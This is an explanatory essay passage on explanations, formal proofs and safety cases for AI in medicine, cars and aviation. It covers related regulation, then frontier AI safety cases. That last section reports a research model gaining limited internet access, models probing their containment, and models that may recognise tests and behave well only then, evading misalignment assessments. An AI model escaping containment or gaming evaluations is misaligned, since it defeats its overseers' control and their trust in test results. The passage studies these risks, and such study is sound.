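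Updates also make it harder to know when to rely on a system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer version isn't necessarily right, so the doctor may need to know what changed. Hatherley also cites evidence that an update can sharply reduce the accuracy of people working with a system, because they have learned when to trust the old version.

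These cases give developers and hospitals a strong reason to investigate how a system works before using it somewhere new, but they don't show that every doctor needs an explanation of every decision.

### One patient and many averages

A doctor may still need reasons when a system's advice seems wrong for a particular patient. Hatherley discusses a specialist and a network that recommend different treatments. The specialist can't question the network as they could a colleague who disagreed. Reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable, but which one that is can depend on the patients used to compare them.

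Suppose the network diagnoses 95% of all patients correctly and the specialist 92%. For patients with kidney disease, the figures are 80% and 88%, and for women with kidney disease, they are 90% and 85%. If the patient is a woman with kidney disease, the last pair of figures seems most relevant. But we could also match her age, medical history and other illnesses, and the more closely a group resembles her, the fewer past cases it contains. A good explanation could help by showing that the network had not taken into account something the specialist knew.

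### What people are owed, and by whom

If a decision harms Tom, telling him that the algorithm is right 95% of the time gives him nothing to challenge, because his case may be among the other 5%. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that people in his position can't be expected to assess a model's reliability themselves. That takes statistical expertise, so the job falls to developers and the authorities who use the model. A public institution that uses an opaque model also faces the question of whether it is exercising its power legitimately.

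Babic and colleagues think a right to justification would meet this need better than a right to explanation, because it would force institutions to state reasons that others can challenge and would show respect for the person who loses out. They acknowledge that institutions could also use justifications merely to placate people. But even an honest justification of the allocation rules won't reveal that somebody entered Tom's blood group incorrectly. To find that error, he needs to know what information the algorithm had about him.

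Explanations can also expose hidden value judgements. Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and patients who can't see that judgement can't object to it. Durán and Jongsma propose showing patients several treatments with their risks and letting them choose. This gives patients much of the control they need, although value judgements built into the algorithm could still affect which treatments are offered.

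Some critics say that doctors can't take responsibility for advice they can't explain. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though many couldn't explain how a scanner works. The comparison is weaker for a program that recommends treatment, because a doctor can examine a scan and form an independent opinion. Responsibility seems to require that doctors know what the system is for, can recognise common signs of failure and are free to refuse its advice. If a hospital ordered its staff to follow every recommendation, it would be unfair to blame them for the results, however good the system's explanations were.

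The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reaches a similar position. It finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues, in reply to London, that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes. If they refuse to use the more accurate system, patients don't benefit from its accuracy.

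### What a proof adds

A formal guarantee can justify relying on a system without explaining how it works. Similarly, a patient can reasonably believe a pathologist's report without being able to read the slide, as long as the pathologist is competent and honest. A proof can remove much of the need to trust an expert, because a small program can check it.

Durán counts formal verification among the things that make an algorithm reliable, but a proof avoids some of the problems with a track record. It applies to every case that meets its conditions, including new situations that fall within the specification, so nobody has to decide which group's average is relevant. However, people usually have to rely on measurements and past experience to judge whether a real patient meets those conditions.

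A proof also justifies relying on a system only for the property it establishes. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Its developers proved that the automated dosing never takes the drug's concentration above the toxic limit, however long the treatment lasts. This property doesn't ensure that the doses are large enough to treat the infection, since a program that never gave any vancomycin would also satisfy it.

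Insulin dosing errors can be even more dangerous. *GlucOS* (2024), which describes a system that combines machine-learned dosing with a formally verified delivery path, notes that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) prove that their insulin controller, a set of formulas that they have tested in simulations, keeps blood glucose within a safe range. The proof assumes limits on how patients respond to insulin, how much meals raise their glucose and how large the estimation errors are. The error limits are three standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds about once in 370 estimates. The proof guarantees safe glucose levels only if its assumptions hold, which is very likely but not certain.

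### A surprising dose of insulin

Suppose a neural network recommends insulin doses in an intensive care unit, and a nurse has to confirm each one. Engineers have proved that when the glucose reading is above 100 milligrams per decilitre, the network never recommends more than

(reading − 100)/30 units,

and that otherwise it recommends none. If the reading is at most 30 too high, each unit lowers glucose by at most 30, and nothing else lowers it, then no recommended dose can take a patient's glucose below 70, a common threshold for low blood sugar.

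One night the reading is 250 and the network recommends 5 units, the most the proof allows. The nurse expected about 2. The display gives no reason for the dose.

If reliance always required an explanation, the nurse would have to reject the recommendation. But the nurse may not be able to fully explain a decision to give 2 units either. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, nurses overruled a dosing program on 59 of 3,285 occasions, nearly always to give less insulin. One of the main reasons was that they felt uneasy about the dose.

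A reliabilist would compare track records. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of 1,550 patients that compared dosing software with trained nurses. The typical patient's glucose was in the target range 67% of the time with the software and 47% of the time when nurses set the doses themselves. Severe low blood sugar was about equally rare in both groups. The software group had more frequent blood tests, which may explain part of the improvement. Nurses still had to confirm each dose and could overrule the software, so the better record belongs to the software and the nurses together.

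This is a good reason to take the network's dose seriously, but the nurse's surprise is evidence that the dose is wrong. Suppose the network gets 1 dose in 1,000 wrong, and a nurse is surprised by 80% of the wrong doses and 1% of the right ones. Out of 100,000 doses, the nurse will be surprised by 80 wrong ones and 999 right ones. A surprising dose therefore has about a 7% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.1% for doses in general. The network is still probably right, but the risk is too high to ignore if an error could kill the patient.

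With the proof, the nurse doesn't have to choose between trusting the network and trusting intuition. If its conditions hold, 5 units can't cause low blood sugar, so fear of an overdose is no reason to give less. The proof doesn't show that 5 units would be better than 2, because every smaller dose is also within the limit. The nurse has to rely on the network's record in trials for evidence that 5 is better.

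It is therefore sensible to check the proof's conditions first. The nurse can take a second blood sample, make sure the patient is still being fed, and see whether an earlier dose is still acting. Suppose the first sample came from a line that also carried a glucose drip, and a new sample from elsewhere reads 130. The first reading was then 120 too high, four times the error the proof allows. Five units could have lowered the patient's glucose by 150, more than the 130 actually present. With the correct reading, the network can recommend at most 1 unit.

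An explanation such as "5 units because the reading is 250" would have directed the nurse to the faulty reading. A printed list of the proof's conditions could do the same, and the nurse could learn it before any emergency. An explanation would be more useful if the network had dozens of inputs and the nurse had time to check only one or two.

Some conditions can't be checked at the bedside. For example, a patient who has just stopped taking steroids may respond to insulin much more strongly than before, and the nurse has no quick way to measure this. In that case it would be safer to give less insulin and test again soon, because the nurse can add more later but, as Singh and colleagues point out, a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

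If the second sample also reads 250 and the nurse has no reason to doubt the other conditions, giving the 5 units is justified, even though nobody has explained why the network chose that dose. If the patient is harmed anyway, the family will want to know which condition failed and who should have noticed. The hospital can answer only if it has recorded the readings, the recommendation and the nurse's checks.

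## Putting proofs and explanations into a safety argument

The nurse's decision to give 5 units of insulin was based on a proof, a record of trials and a second blood sample, none of which would have been enough alone. Engineers who have to justify a whole system usually combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Nuclear and railway engineers write them too.

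To build a safety argument, engineers state a top claim about the system and the conditions in which people will use it. They break this claim into subclaims until a single kind of evidence can support each one. They also write down the assumptions the argument depends on. The step from the subclaims to the top claim is the hardest to check, because even if every subclaim is true, something nobody thought of can still cause an accident.

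### A safety case for the braking network

"The car is safe" would be a hopeless top claim, since the car-park fault and the wet-road crash both refute it. A narrower claim has a better chance:

at a steady speed between 54 and 65 km/h, the car stops before it hits any stationary obstacle.

In the units used earlier, 54 km/h is s = 0.6, and an obstacle 40 metres away has p = 0.6. The argument is that the brakes come on by the time the obstacle is 40 metres away, and that the car can stop in that distance. At 65 km/h the car travels 7.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the brakes take hold, and another 32.6 metres while slowing by 5 metres per second every second. That leaves about 20 centimetres to spare. The engineers assume that the obstacle is in view from at least 40 metres away and that the chip computes the score accurately.

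| Subclaim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The network brakes whenever the true s and p are at least 0.6, if each reading is off by less than 0.05 | Proof |
| Each reading is off by less than 0.05 | Field data |
| The brakes take hold within 0.4 seconds and slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second | Track tests |
| The engineers have not missed a requirement | Reading the model |
| The car notices when the assumed conditions no longer hold | Runtime monitoring |
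| After an accident, investigators can find out which subclaim was false | Recordings and explanations of single decisions |

The proof covers every combination of readings, and the engineers can run the verifier again whenever they retrain the network. To show that the readings are accurate, they need recordings of real encounters in which they know the true speed and distance. If 3,000 encounters contain no large error, the engineers can be 95% confident, by the calculation used for insulin doses, that such errors occur in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, they would need about three million encounters without a large error.

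If the subclaims imply the top claim, the top claim's chance of failing is at most the sum of the subclaims' chances. Suppose these are 1 in 1,000 for the sensors, 1 in 10,000 for the brakes and zero for the network. The top claim's chance of failing is then at most 1.1 in 1,000. Replacing the proof with tests that left a 1 in 100,000 chance of a network fault would raise that bound by only about 1%, so the manufacturer would do better to spend its money on sensors.

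The engineers can look for missing requirements by reading the rule that is equivalent to the network. On a dry road, the car brakes only if s + p is above 1.1 and p is above 0.55. But s falls as the car slows down, so the network may release the brakes before the car has stopped. Suppose the car is doing 65 km/h and starts braking 45 metres from the obstacle. When it has slowed to 24 km/h, with 17 metres to go, s + p has dropped to 1.1 and the brakes release. They come on again as the obstacle gets nearer and release again as the car slows, and the car hits the obstacle at 9 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it doesn't apply when s is below 0.6.

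The engineers therefore add a requirement that once the brakes come on, they stay on until the car has stopped. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this, and a program verifier can prove that they do. With a large network, whose internals researchers can read only in part, the engineers would have to rely more on simulations to find such gaps.

While the car is moving, a monitor compares the camera's distance measurement with the radar's and estimates tire grip from wheel slip. If the two measurements disagree or the grip is too low, the monitor warns the driver not to depend on automatic braking. It won't detect an error that affects both sensors equally.

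Suppose the car hits a parked van at 60 km/h in fog without braking. The recording shows a proximity reading of 0.4 just before the crash, and the abductive explanation for not braking contains only that reading. Investigators can compare the reading with the van's actual position and conclude that the subclaim about sensor accuracy was false. The manufacturer then knows to correct that part of the argument and check the same sensor in its other cars, instead of retraining a network that did what its engineers had proved it would.

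People can write all this down without thinking it through. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod must be safe after such a long record. A reviewer should therefore try to refute each subclaim, not just check that it has a document attached.

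### Guarantees, statistics and explanations

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) give an early version of this division of labour in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They recommend theoretical guarantees when people can fully formalise both the problem and the solution, as in encryption and vote counting, but expect most problems not to qualify. They recommend statistical evidence when people can define a good outcome precisely and can accept waiting for some bad outcomes in order to measure them, and explanation when the objectives are unclear or the inputs might be wrong.

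Assessing a brake from statistics means waiting for bad outcomes, which is one reason to prove what one can about it. Statistics also can't establish who or what was to blame for a particular accident. In one example, an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. That record is a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't show whether the system was at fault in a given crash.

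Doshi-Velez and colleagues want an explanation to answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

An investigator can often answer questions about why an AI system made a decision by running it again on altered inputs, so the manufacturer doesn't have to reveal how the system works inside. But this is possible only if the system stored its original inputs. A doctor can usually explain a diagnosis months later, whereas the designers of an AI system have to plan for such questions in advance.

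Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that under US product liability law, someone hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without having to explain how the company made its design decision. This is meant to make manufacturers responsible for inspecting and testing what they sell.

They call guarantees "a form of perfect accountability", which is too generous, because even the proofs behind most encryption assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and nobody has proved that they are. They also discuss guarantees, statistics and explanations mainly as alternatives, with one chosen for a whole problem. The braking example suggests choosing separately for each subclaim, since a single car contains a network that engineers can verify and a sensor they can only measure.

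### Certifying machine learning in aircraft

Regulators differ in how they weigh these kinds of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published unusually detailed guidance. Its March 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The central requirement is learning assurance, evidence that the developers have managed the data, training and testing well enough for the system to perform as intended within a defined operational domain, the conditions in which people will use it.

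The concept paper treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, and describes explanation as "impractical" without confidence in the system's performance. This order is sensible because an explanation of a network that fails half its tests may help an engineer repair the network, but gives a certifier no reason to approve it.

Formal methods can supply part of the assurance. In 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how to use them on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. Proofs are easier to use for a network like this than for a camera system that detects runways, because engineers can describe the network's inputs and required behaviour with numbers.

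EASA wants applicants to identify everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, including engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, and to describe what each group needs. The explanations should at least help these people understand how inputs lead to outputs, find remaining bias and look for unintended behaviour. Possible methods include heat maps and local approximations like those LIME produces. EASA presents these methods as illustrations and expects better practices to emerge from research, which seems wise given how often such methods disagree.

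A pilot needs something simpler, and the concept paper suggests that explanations of single outputs may suit people who aren't experts in machine learning. It also calls for systems that can indicate the level of confidence in an output. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational domain, in both range and distribution. For example, the braking car's readings could all be within the tested range, but if the car now meets ten times as many fast approaches as it did in testing, its measured failure rate may no longer apply.

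Recordings have to be good enough for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and the system's interactions with its user. EASA also wants operators to use recorded data to check that they are using the system safely, and manufacturers to use it to detect drift from the original conditions. An official air accident investigation aims to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, but a court could use the same data to address many of the same questions.

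In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a software tool may not need its own approval if people independently verify all its outputs. If they rely on its outputs without this check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. This gives manufacturers a reason to use certifying algorithms, whose answers are easy to check.

Much of this is still guidance or a proposal. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft of the next concept paper in June, with comments open until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. In all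 these documents, most of the evidence comes from testing and monitoring within a defined domain. A proof can provide some of that evidence, and explanations help people find faults, use the system and investigate accidents.

### The EU's AI Act

The aviation proposals respond to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. Those systems include safety components of many regulated products, as well as systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage.

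Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions. None of these articles requires a mathematical proof or prescribes a method of explanation. Developers usually show accuracy and robustness by testing, but they could offer a proof of local robustness as further evidence.

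Article 14 depends on people noticing when a system is wrong. The experiments on reliance give little reason to expect that an explanation will be enough for them to do so, and EASA warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough without a realistic role, training and a way to recover from errors.

Explanation matters more in Article 86. If an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes it has harmed their health, safety or rights, they can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A rejected job applicant could use this right. The article covers most of the listed uses but not safety components of products, so it would not apply to someone hit by the braking car.

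The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), from a European research project, reports that other new rules apply from 2 December 2026. The Act doesn't impose the high-risk requirements directly on cars and aircraft, but lawmakers have to take those requirements into account when they write the rules for each industry.

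### Medical devices in the United States

In US law, an explanation can determine whether a program counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. Lawmakers presumably expected clinicians who can review the reasons to catch mistakes, but GPT-4's written reasoning didn't noticeably help radiologists do so.

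For software that does count as a device, the evidence for safety comes mainly from testing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that developers describe their data, report performance for relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device in use. Developers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates, including how they will test each one. Such a plan addresses part of the problem that updates cause for doctors.

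In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, the FDA also recommended that manufacturers submit a "safety assurance case". The maker of an insulin pump with a verified dose limit could use this document to present the proof alongside evidence that glucose readings are accurate enough for the proof to apply.

### When developers have neither proofs nor full explanations

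Companies that train the most capable AI models can put much less in a safety case, because they can prove little about their models and only partly explain them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

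OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) puts much of its emphasis on containment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before the model is released.

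Proofs are promising for containment because whether a program can reach the internet depends mostly on ordinary software and hardware, and ARIA is already funding such work. But a perfectly contained model could still mislead the people who read its output, and nobody has formally stated what a proof would have to show to rule that out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, comes close to the layout of a safety case. It arranges the argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers don't want, into eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as doing harm without being noticed. Another is that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour and has escaped Anthropic's notice is very unlikely. Four subclaims support this:

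- experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely;
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely;
- the training processes used for these models make it somewhat unlikely;
- the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment make it unlikely.

Anthropic can reach "very unlikely" only by combining these judgements. Combining them helps less if they could all be wrong for the same reason, just as snow could block both the camera and the radar. For example, a dangerous model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass both the tests for covert capabilities and the alignment assessment. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

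In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

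This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. An aircraft manufacturer has no such veto over EASA. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

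Limited capability is a legitimate reason to consider a system safe. A car that can't exceed walking pace doesn't need very good brakes, but its safety case has to change if someone fits a bigger engine. Safety cases for AI models may soon have to change for the same reason. In METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with much greater access to Anthropic's data agreed that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development.
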